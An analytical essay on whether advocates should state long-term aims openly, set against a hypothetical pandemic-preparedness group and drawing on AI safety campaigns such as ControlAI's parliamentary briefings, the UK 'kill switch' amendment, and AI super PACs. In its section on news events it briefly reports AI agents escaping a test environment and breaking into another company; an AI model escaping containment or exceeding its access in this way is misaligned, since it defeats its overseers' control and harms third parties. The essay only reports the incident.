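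Discretion is of little use if the law's purpose is too narrow. An agency set up to keep hospitals supplied with masks has no grounds to inspect a laboratory, but one set up to protect the public from dangerous pathogens, whatever their origin, could at least argue that it does. A broad purpose may attract more opponents, and the law would still need precise drafting. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a recent British AI bill that experts criticised for its loose definitions. But a broad purpose also requires Ready Wards to mention engineered pathogens while Parliament is still debating the law, which would make its later request for a treaty much less surprising.

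Review clauses deal most directly with Samin's objection. Leipprand and colleagues expected monitoring and review to help governments learn where a policy falls short, and they say such learning may help make stricter policy possible. The hospital law could require a public report every three years on which biological threats the country still cannot handle. Full warehouses would then not be enough to end the discussion. The reviews would also give opponents a regular chance to weaken the law, so Ready Wards would need supporters in Parliament each time.

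The law would also need to keep costs down, since Germany's scheme nearly lost public support over a surcharge. Even a cheap, flexible and well-reviewed law would not allow a health agency to sign a treaty. The agency could write domestic rules for screening DNA orders, which diplomats might later use as a model.

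## Stating the long-term aim from the start

The fifth premise of the indirect route is that it works better than the direct approach. This depends partly on the Ready Wards founders' guess that a minister would turn away strangers who asked for a treaty. The best test of such a guess is in AI policy, where some advocates have approached legislators they had never met and immediately told them that AI could cause human extinction.

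### Soares's argument

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that people who fear extinction from AI should tell politicians so, instead of raising a milder danger they think is easier to accept. His argument has three main premises.

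1. Listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. If an advocate brings up extinction as though it were embarrassing, a politician is likely to treat it that way too. Her cool response then shows little about how she would have taken a plain statement.
2. Softened claims sound evasive. A listener who senses that a speaker is more worried than his proposal implies becomes suspicious, or concludes that the problem must be minor.
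3. Advocates mistake their own discomfort for likely rejection. Saying something far from the consensus feels unpleasant, so they assume it would also go down badly.

Soares illustrated the second premise with SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had urged its drafters to write explicitly about extinction. The bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and he thought that anyone who knew what the drafters feared would wonder why they were asking for so little. Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance had both described AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary new industry, which suggested to him that the real message was not getting through. One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares conceded that both of them had read the events as support for what they already thought.

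His evidence for the third premise includes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and their boldest remark was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that the bigger worry was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, which might wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

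Soares also described early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Five of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private had yet endorsed it in public. His evidence suggests that politicians may be easier to convince than advocates think, but still reluctant to agree publicly.

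Advocates sometimes leave their long-term concerns out of what they tell officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but their submission named no specific risk because they feared officials would then dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA considered it for two weeks and declined to sign.

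### Objections to speaking bluntly

Readers of Soares's post mostly accepted that advocates should not sound ashamed, but the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought it was a mistake to act as if a belief were obvious when the listener does not find it obvious. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks she is stupid, and she loses an easy opening to say she disagrees. Shlegeris recommended stating concerns plainly while saying which ones are harder to accept. Most people will more readily believe that AI matters enormously than that an AI might try to seize what humans have.

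Soares replied that nobody should pretend to be certain or condescend. He wanted advocates to start with what they were confident about, that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and not get lost in whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%. He added that courage depends on what advocates say, not on their tone. An advocate can tell a senator that she doesn't have to agree, offer to explain his reasons whenever she likes, and meanwhile work with her where their interests overlap.

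One commenter who leaned towards the 25% view could not honestly tell politicians that AI development "should stop" without specifying how, because some ways of stopping it would make matters worse. The commenter compared this with Iranian leftists who had argued confidently that the Shah's regime must end, even though much depended on what replaced it. Founders who want a treaty but are unsure about its terms have a similar problem, and to speak plainly, they would have to admit that they are unsure.

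In the dispute over SB 1047, a critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since AI companies and investors had led the campaign against it. Soares had no strong view on whether a blunter bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this might be hindsight. His case for bluntness is therefore mainly about changing what politicians are willing to discuss, which takes longer than winning a vote.

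### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. Its advisers explained the risk of extinction in the first meeting and asked each politician to support a public statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had done so, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three advisers held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards.

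These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. García Martínez, one of the advisers, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met knew little about AI beyond the occasional use of a chatbot. Many welcomed a 45-minute briefing in which they could ask basic questions, because their staff had no time to research the subject. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed had signed the statement, though people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would ever sign one so strongly worded.

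García Martínez wrote that an adviser at a campaign group lacks the authority to claim convincingly that AI could cause extinction. She therefore began with a 2023 statement that called this risk a global priority, and handed over the list of signatories, which included Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading AI companies. If a politician suspected the company heads of advertising their products, she pointed to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely.

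ControlAI didn't need much credibility of its own because it relied on other people's. Ready Wards could do the same only if eminent virologists, and preferably some biotechnology executives, had said publicly that engineered pathogens might kill most of humanity. Without such statements, the minister would have to rely on the word of six strangers.

### How it compares with other campaigns

lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns. Two of these are of little use for judging parliamentary recruitment, because Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters and a pledge by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected councillors. Three others were networks or informal groups that asked politicians for a looser commitment or built up their numbers over many years. The remaining three are closer. In the table, the last column is simple division using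 the assessment's figures.

| Campaign | Politicians signed | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | about 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |

Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took much longer than ControlAI but achieved about as much per employee working on Parliament. It also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to press their representatives, and it started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press. ControlAI had neither, and when it began, hardly any British politician had spoken about extinction from AI. Its speed is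 impressive for a new issue, though its efficiency is less exceptional than the total suggests.

The Big Ask is the most important comparison for policy. Friends of the Earth started the campaign in 2005 to demand a law requiring the government to cut emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support, which carries little political risk for an MP. Friends of the Earth needed many more staff and supporters for each signature than ControlAI did, but it won the law it wanted when the Climate Change Act passed in November 2008.

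### What the signatures are worth

ControlAI commented on the assessment before publication, and its staff supplied much of the data. ControlAI's conversion rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet. The Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The other 93% include MPs who never answered an email, some of whom may have thought the subject absurd.

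The figures also imply that many politicians signed without a briefing. A 48.5% success rate across 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, and emails from ControlAI's subscribers account for perhaps five to ten more. Some of the other signatories presumably needed little persuading. That is good news for the campaign because it means support already existed, but it is weaker evidence that briefings change minds. The CeSIA essay cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. ControlAI's meetings were longer, but a rate near one in two probably reflects receptive listeners and an easy request as well as persuasion.

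The request was milder than the word "extinction" suggests. Signatories endorsed a text that attributes the extinction warning to scientists and company heads, says that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and calls on Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation". A Labour MP who signed was asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised. lgonza and their co-author rate the commitment as high, and publicly backing such a warning could attract ridicule, but it is a much smaller step than voting against one's party.

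Ministers were hearing mostly from companies. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, they held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to official records. The department responsible for technology met industry nearly nine times as often as it met everyone else combined. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all the non-industry groups together had 28. ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, who can raise an issue but seldom decide it.

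### From signatures to legislation

The campaign's first attempt at binding law was an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled in March 2026 as New Clause 12. It would have given ministers a last-resort power to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* noted that the government had not endorsed it.

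The Commons finished work on the bill on 16 June without adopting the clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments MPs voted on that day, and NC12 is not among them. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in the Lords. The government rejected it, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) reported. In October the government tabled its own, much milder amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes this as a way to learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring.

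Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Fewer people backed the bill than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. The organisers may have had little time to collect names, but some supporters of "binding regulation" may not have wanted a ban.

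Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, though backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support. On 18 November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the Plaid Cymru MP would soon lead the debate. Over two years, the direct approach had repeatedly brought the danger of superintelligence before Parliament but had not produced a binding rule.

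### How the news changed the audience

Politicians were paying more attention to AI by the end of 2026 than when ControlAI began. In the United States, the CeSIA essay counts 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches humans across the board, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay says the number doubled roughly every five and a half months, but growth from five to 40 over some 40 months would mean about one doubling a year, so the faster rate must describe a shorter period or a different starting point. Talking about the danger is much easier than acting on it, and the author could name only about three members who were pushing for safety even when it put them at some disadvantage.

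New AI systems alone did not persuade officials. When Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that its model Mythos had found thousands of security flaws, the CeSIA author used the news in meetings with ministers' staff. The staff became more interested in cyberattacks, but their interest went no further, and some asked whether the news was "just hype". They needed to hear from somebody they trusted that the company was good at marketing and that the underlying trend was real.

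Events in the following months were harder to dismiss. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed. Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's own chief executive, Miotti, credited the warning with waking lawmakers around the world up to the threat.

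By November the Commons business and science committee was calling for an AI safety law and a regulator with the power to pause dangerous training, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reported. At the end of the month Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that humans must always keep control of it. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and does not mention the campaign.

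The campaign's influence is hard to separate from that of the news. Most of ControlAI's signatures came before the July break-in, and Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* shows that a Labour peer was already arguing for an international pause in February. So the campaign did more than benefit from the summer's events, and may have prepared MPs to understand them. Still, the people who seem to have influenced the prime minister were insiders and technical experts who already had standing with him, which somewhat supports the idea behind the indirect route.

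### Which approach does better

ControlAI's results are strong evidence against the claim that no politician will listen to an unknown group that talks about extinction. They also make the indirect route harder to justify. In the earlier three-year example, about 55% of the standing earned on hospitals had to carry over. If a group that asked for the treaty openly could increase its standing by 30% a year instead of 15%, the required share would rise to 80%. Signatures are a poor measure of standing, so nobody can calculate the right growth rate from ControlAI's figures, but it is evidently above zero.

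The existing evidence cannot show that stating the long-term aim from the start works better than earning credibility on another issue first, because nobody has tested the second approach in a comparable way. A fair trial would randomly divide a few hundred uncommitted politicians into two groups. Advisers would tell one group about the long-term danger and make a request at the first meeting. They would spend a year helping the other group with a more immediate problem, then raise the danger and make the same request. Researchers would have to track votes and other politically risky acts, as well as signatures, for years afterwards.

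The results may also depend on the audience. Extinction did badly in the British trial that tested which harms mobilise the public, but many legislators were willing to discuss it in private and then sign a statement. Diplomats may respond differently from both groups. The CeSIA author says that international institutions invite the think tank partly because it seems serious and technical, and that groups known purely for advocacy meet a "glass ceiling" there. The author still favours more openness, but suggests that some organisations should campaign from outside while others work within institutions, and accepts that an adviser might leave catastrophic risk out of a first meeting if he can win something useful that does not depend on it.

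Ready Wards can help hospitals and still be candid about its long-term aim. Its founders could tell the minister in the first meeting that they worry most about engineered pandemics, that they would eventually like a treaty, and that they can help with her stockpiles whether or not she agrees. Some officials would think them odd and stop returning their calls. Those who stayed in touch would judge the group's work on masks knowing why it was doing it.

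## What happens when the long-term aim was hidden

If Ready Wards tells the minister about the treaty at the first meeting, nobody can reveal it to her later. If the group keeps quiet, she may first hear about it from a journalist, a rival or a former employee. She would then have to decide whether the group had misled her, which depends on what it had said in the meantime.

### Four degrees of disclosure

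1. Full disclosure. The founders say at the outset that they worry most about engineered pandemics and hope for a treaty.
2. Silence unless asked. They talk about beds and masks, but if anyone asks what else they want, they answer truthfully.
3. A false reason. They tell the minister that a bad influenza winter led them to start the group and that they have no interest in anything beyond hospitals.
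4. Support for a policy they don't believe in. The minister is proud of her plan to put thermal cameras in airports. The founders think the cameras are useless, but they praise them in public to win a seat on her advisory panel.

The second case is usually no more deceptive than the first, because nobody expects a lobbyist to start a meeting about hospital beds by listing his other aims. It becomes deceptive if the group encourages a false belief, for example by publishing a statement of its goals that omits the treaty, or if it takes a post whose holders must declare their interests. It also relies on the minister knowing what to ask, and an official who has never thought about engineered pathogens is unlikely to ask a hospital group whether it wants a treaty on them.

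In the third case, the group lies about its motives, even if all its influenza figures are correct. The founders do care about ordinary influenza, so they can honestly give it as one reason for more beds, but not as the only reason.

In the fourth case the group also deceives the minister about the policy itself. She may take its praise as independent evidence that the cameras work, and spend money on them that could have bought beds. This harm occurs even if nobody discovers the treaty plan, and a group that had been open about the treaty could still cause it. The founders could avoid it by offering an open bargain, in which they tell her that they doubt the cameras will work but will not campaign against them if she sends an observer to talks on laboratory safety.

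### The newspaper test

Mikhail Samin, who warned that narrow AI laws can make broader ones harder to pass, also proposed a test for plans of this kind in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*. He wrote that a plan is bad if it stops working when the people an advocate wants to befriend read about it in a newspaper. He imagined an article accusing advocates of infiltrating political elites to hold back a valuable technology because they fear the Terminator. On the fourth case, he wrote that it seems wrong to propose policies one doesn't believe in to look like an expert and gain influence.

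Full disclosure passes the test, since the minister would already know what the article was about. Silence passes if she decides she could have asked. A false reason fails, and so does false praise for the cameras. But the test measures how fragile a plan is, which is slightly different from how honest it is. An unfair article might make an honest group fail, and a dishonest group might pass because its friends in the ministry did not mind.

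One reader thought Samin's worry was unrealistic. He argued that an advocate who held back his main concern would not seem unusually dishonest, because people in public life so often say things to show which side they are on. He thought many effective altruists were already talking loudly about near-term policies and mentioning extinction only as much as was politically useful.

This is a reasonable defence of silence, since ministers also lead with whichever reason is most popular and can hardly object when a lobbyist does the same. It is a poor defence of the third and fourth cases, because a minister values Ready Wards for being a group whose word she thinks she can take. She discounts what her party colleagues say because she expects them to speak strategically, and if she had expected the same from the group, its praise would have been worth little to her.

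Samin moved some way towards the reader's view. After talking to people who work in policy, he wrote that it might be fine to use other risks to get a meeting and then talk about existential risks as well. An advocate who does this leaves the long-term aim unmentioned for part of a meeting, whereas Ready Wards might do so for ten years.

Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank called the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, made a related proposal in 2025 in the newsletter Transformer. Governments were losing interest in AI safety at the time. The series of summits that Britain had begun in 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit" had become the "AI Action Summit" by the time it reached Paris. One response, according to Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, is to accept this and look for policies that reduce the risks of AI and also "genuinely" serve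 other goals. She ruled out presenting safety policies under false pretences. Her examples were:

- using AI to develop vaccines, which would promote innovation and could protect people from pathogens designed with AI
- improving governments' ability to monitor what AI can do, which would also help them with industrial policy and national security
- preparing for crises such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure, which could happen within a year.

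Hospital preparedness meets Whittlestone's standard because it would help in either kind of pandemic, but the airport cameras don't. The standard therefore excludes the fourth case, but it doesn't settle whether the group should mention its second goal. If the group never did, the minister might still be annoyed to learn of the treaty from a newspaper, but her complaint would be weaker because the stockpile she paid for would be as useful as the group had told her.

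### What exposure would cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 15% chance each year that the minister learns of the treaty plan from somebody else, and that this would leave Ready Wards with a fifth of its standing. Over five years, the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%

and the share of its standing that the group can expect to keep is

0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 55%

The group would also lose some standing if it told her its long-term aim at the outset. But hiding the aim works better on average only if the group would lose more than about 45% of its standing by telling her.

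| Years of concealment | Chance of exposure | Expected share kept | Concealment pays only if disclosure would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 39% | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 56% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 36% | 64% |

Concealment is therefore least risky for a group that wants one quick favour, but the indirect route takes years. The table also overstates the value of concealment, because it is based on the assumption that a group nobody exposes keeps all its standing. Ready Wards eventually has to tell the minister about the treaty in order to ask for it. If the founders lost a fifth of their standing by telling the minister after five years, the share they could expect to keep would fall to 47%, and concealment would be the better choice only if early disclosure lost them more than 53%. The yearly chance of exposure would probably also rise as the founders grew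 close to the minister, because journalists would be more likely to investigate them than six unknown people.

The result depends heavily on how much standing the founders keep after exposure. The minister might forgive them more readily for keeping quiet than for lying. With half their standing left instead of a fifth, concealing the aim for five years would leave them better off if disclosure would reduce their standing by more than about 28%. None of this makes lying acceptable, and the founders may refuse to lie whatever the numbers are.

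A single discovery can plausibly undo years of good work. In Sobel's simple model of credibility, one lie ends an adviser's influence. The psychologist Paul Slovic found a less extreme version of this in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about the managers of a nuclear power plant near their community. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, was much more likely to get the top rating than good news, such as a year without reported problems.

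Slovic gave several reasons for this. Bad events are easier to notice because they are definite incidents, while good management mostly means that nothing happens. People also find bad news more believable than good news, and once they distrust someone, they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

Slovic's data support the direction of the effect more than its size. The students were imagining how they would feel, and the good and bad items were not equally important. A cover-up reveals more about a manager than one quiet year does, so people could sensibly react more strongly to it even without any general bias towards bad news. Slovic also found a substantial effect from one piece of good news, which described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut down the plant. Ready Wards might similarly earn more trust by giving outsiders some power over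 it, such as a right to read and publish its strategy, than by producing another year of accurate figures.

### Carrick Flynn and Sam Bankman-Fried

Advocates may lose trust after a news story for reasons other than concealment. One test is whether they would have kept that trust if they had stated their aims from the start.

Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. His platform emphasised economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*, he was the effective altruism movement's first political candidate. A political committee established by Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported him with $11 million. Flynn had grown up in Oregon, but he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections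 and few people in the district had met him. One voter called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and another thought he was a Russian bot. He lost the Democratic primary to Andrea Salinas, a more experienced politician.

Flynn was open about his interest in pandemics. MIT Technology Review reported that many Oregonians found this focus far-fetched, even during a pandemic. Voters could not see why a cryptocurrency billionaire would spend so much on a stranger, so they suspected that outside financial interests were using Flynn. Disclosure doesn't help much when the true motive sounds less plausible than a selfish one. Still, he was a newcomer facing a stronger candidate and might have lost whatever his platform or donor.

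Bankman-Fried spent much more than this on pandemic preparedness. By August 2022 his committee had distributed $24 million to candidates who supported it. His brother ran a separate group, Guarding Against Pandemics. Together with the political arm of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, it spent over $18 million to put a tax for pandemic research on the California ballot. Bankman-Fried donated mainly to Democrats, while Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, funded a committee that concentrated on Republicans.

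FTX collapsed that November. A year later, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Evidence at the trial showed that FTX customers' money had paid for political donations. Salame and a third executive, Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful donations in their own names with money from Bankman-Fried's companies. The jury did not decide whether Bankman-Fried himself had broken campaign finance law. Prosecutors had dropped that charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him on it.

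The concealment here was about who was paying and where the money came from. The candidates presumably knew nothing about it and could not have disclosed it. Pandemic groups that had fully described their long-term aims would have suffered just as much from taking his money. The funder's conduct caused this harm, and groups can protect against it by checking donors carefully and not depending on one of them.

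Such harm can also tempt people to hide things that were previously harmless. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) wrote about Daniel Colson, who led a new group that wanted political action against catastrophic risks from AI. Colson had recently tried to distance himself from effective altruism, which was in difficulty after Bankman-Fried's arrest. But Matsakis had found a 2016 speaker biography that listed him as co-director of a project to start effective altruist groups at every college. He may have changed his mind in the seven years since, but his attempt to distance himself made an ordinary student project look like something he had wanted to keep quiet.

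### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Lazzaro's (2023) summary, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the three senators leading work on AI with the majority leader each had one of these specialists. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

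The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for staff in government. But many of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that trains the fellows and helps place them, rejected this. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows, but that he had run the project independently. Horizon takes no positions on policy, and it refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowships to influence specific decisions. The fellows and the offices that host them decide what they work on. One fellow had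 helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Some of those who had come from AI companies were quite critical of their former employers.

Zwetsloot's reply deals well with the charge that donors tell fellows what to do, but less well with the possibility that donors don't need to. A donor who believes AI is dangerous might pay for experts because the donor expects anyone who understands the technology to become worried about it. Hiring experts would then serve both goals, as Whittlestone recommends, and the donor could say so openly.

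In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the accusation, reporting that another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also reported that some fellows had worked on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill giving American customers priority in buying such chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. A person close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

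The critics disagreed about whom the fellows were serving. Critics in Politico thought the fellows' work would spare AI companies from regulation. The Examiner emphasised a policy that chipmakers such as Nvidia have good reason to dislike, but it also quoted a campaigner who accused the AI industry of inserting its own staff into Congress. People who are unsure of a group's motive can suspect the one that worries them most.

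Neither report shows that a fellow lied to a host office, and the offices presumably knew who was paying. By 2025 Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones, so it had evidently not lost four fifths of its standing after two years of unfriendly coverage. Offices are short of staff and may overlook a lot for a free expert. But nobody has counted the offices that turned fellows away because of the coverage, so the damage could be larger than it looks.

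### The political committees of 2025 and 2026

The dispute over who should influence AI policy then moved into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. The network wanted light federal rules to replace state laws. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, responded with Public First, which backs candidates who want to regulate AI. Its nonprofit arm doesn't have to name its donors, and as of April 2026 it had disclosed only one, Anthropic, which gave $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

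Both networks often advertised on subjects other than AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, described a Leading the Future ad that praised a Texan as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. An ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted President Trump's praise of her. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found this ad and several others too generic to reveal what the funders wanted. The committees' names, such as American Mission, were equally uninformative. These ads are close to the second case, except that voters who see them can't ask the funders what else they want.

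Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores went further. Bores had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. One ad attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration enforcement agency ICE. But Wright (2026) pointed out in *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had helped launch Leading the Future. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of the ICE contract and that his attackers had profited from it. The funders evidently opposed him because of his AI law, so the ad is a good example of giving a false reason.

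It is hard to tell whether giving a false reason hurt the network. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) says that when the network openly named Bores as its first target in November 2025, the attention helped him, so candour was the more damaging choice there. Bores lost the primary in June, although NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future only $8 million opposing him. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the only race up to then in which the two sides had fought each other directly, so there is no similar race to compare it with.

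The victory did other damage. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. AI committees on both sides also became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and observers he interviewed attributed this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Disclosing the motive behind the ICE ad would not have prevented any of this, because voters disliked the industry for its own actions and the harm came mainly from who the funders were and what they did.

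By NDTV Profit's count, ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won in November, as did 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future supported, with two races still undecided. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, however. Politicians who win with help on other subjects have not promised anything on the subject the funder cares about, and some winners turned out to disagree with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

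Openness has a drawback that the exposure arithmetic leaves out. Before the elections, Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* described how a hostile committee could isolate AI safety groups without buying any ads. It would telephone a congressional office, mention its $100 million, and read out a list of organisations it hoped the office was not talking to. Most voters care little about the dangers of the most advanced models, so an office would lose little by dropping those groups. Child safety groups and trade unions might then hold their own meetings without the AI safety groups, to avoid attracting the same opponents.

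A group that has publicly declared its aims is easy to put on such a list, but a hospital charity would be left off. Leicht was describing a possibility, and the public's growing distrust of AI has since made the threat less frightening. After the elections, one former White House adviser expected members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. But such a threat remains the best practical reason to keep quiet about a long-term aim, and Ready Wards would have to consider it if the biotechnology industry set up its own committee.

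### Association with one party

Advocates can also lose standing because officials link their cause to the other party. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included some measures safety advocates had wanted, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some advocates believe that working through one administration created lasting Republican opposition to AI safety, which had been a fairly nonpartisan issue. Others think Republicans were mainly rejecting regulation and anything Biden had done, and were still willing to discuss catastrophic risks in private.

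Neither account involves a hidden aim. Even if the advocates had published every conversation with the White House, the order would still have been Biden's. Support from named Republicans before it was issued might have helped, but an executive order needs no votes in Congress, so nobody had to seek it.

Trying to appeal to both parties can lead a group back into concealment. Public First has separate committees, including one aimed at Republicans, and Bankman-Fried's circle also funded both sides. A group can support politicians of both parties honestly if it gives them all the same account of what it wants. Its support is harder to defend if each audience hears only the message that suits it, because a reporter can compare the two messages. If Ready Wards wants sponsors for its treaty from the government and the opposition, it should send both the same letter.

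## Why the strategy can look self-serving inside a movement

Even if Ready Wards is completely open with ministers, it may still worry its allies, the other people who fear engineered pandemics. They see the founders gain a seat on the ministry's advisory panel, a bigger budget and invitations to speak. The founders say all of this is for the treaty, and they may well mean it. But a founder who wanted influence for himself would spend these years in much the same way, raising money, hiring people who agree with him and avoiding quarrels with the minister.

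Like the minister, allies can learn about a founder's motives only from choices that a devoted founder and a careerist would make differently. Suppose a better-qualified group wants the panel seat, and an ally thinks the founder is equally likely to be devoted or a careerist. In this invented example, a devoted founder would give up the seat 60% of the time and a careerist 10%. The ally's confidence that he is devoted would rise from 50% to 86% if he gave it up, and fall to 31% if he kept it. The indirect route leaves allies with little such evidence, because it gives even a devoted founder a good reason to keep the seat.

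Founders may be unsure of their own motives too. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026) recalls feeling "kind of gross" about the money that poured into effective altruism before FTX collapsed. To check his motives, he imagined taking various tempting jobs at his current salary, or without getting any closer to power, and found that they lost all their appeal. A founder of Ready Wards could similarly ask whether he would want the panel seat if nobody knew he had it.

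### Structural power-seeking

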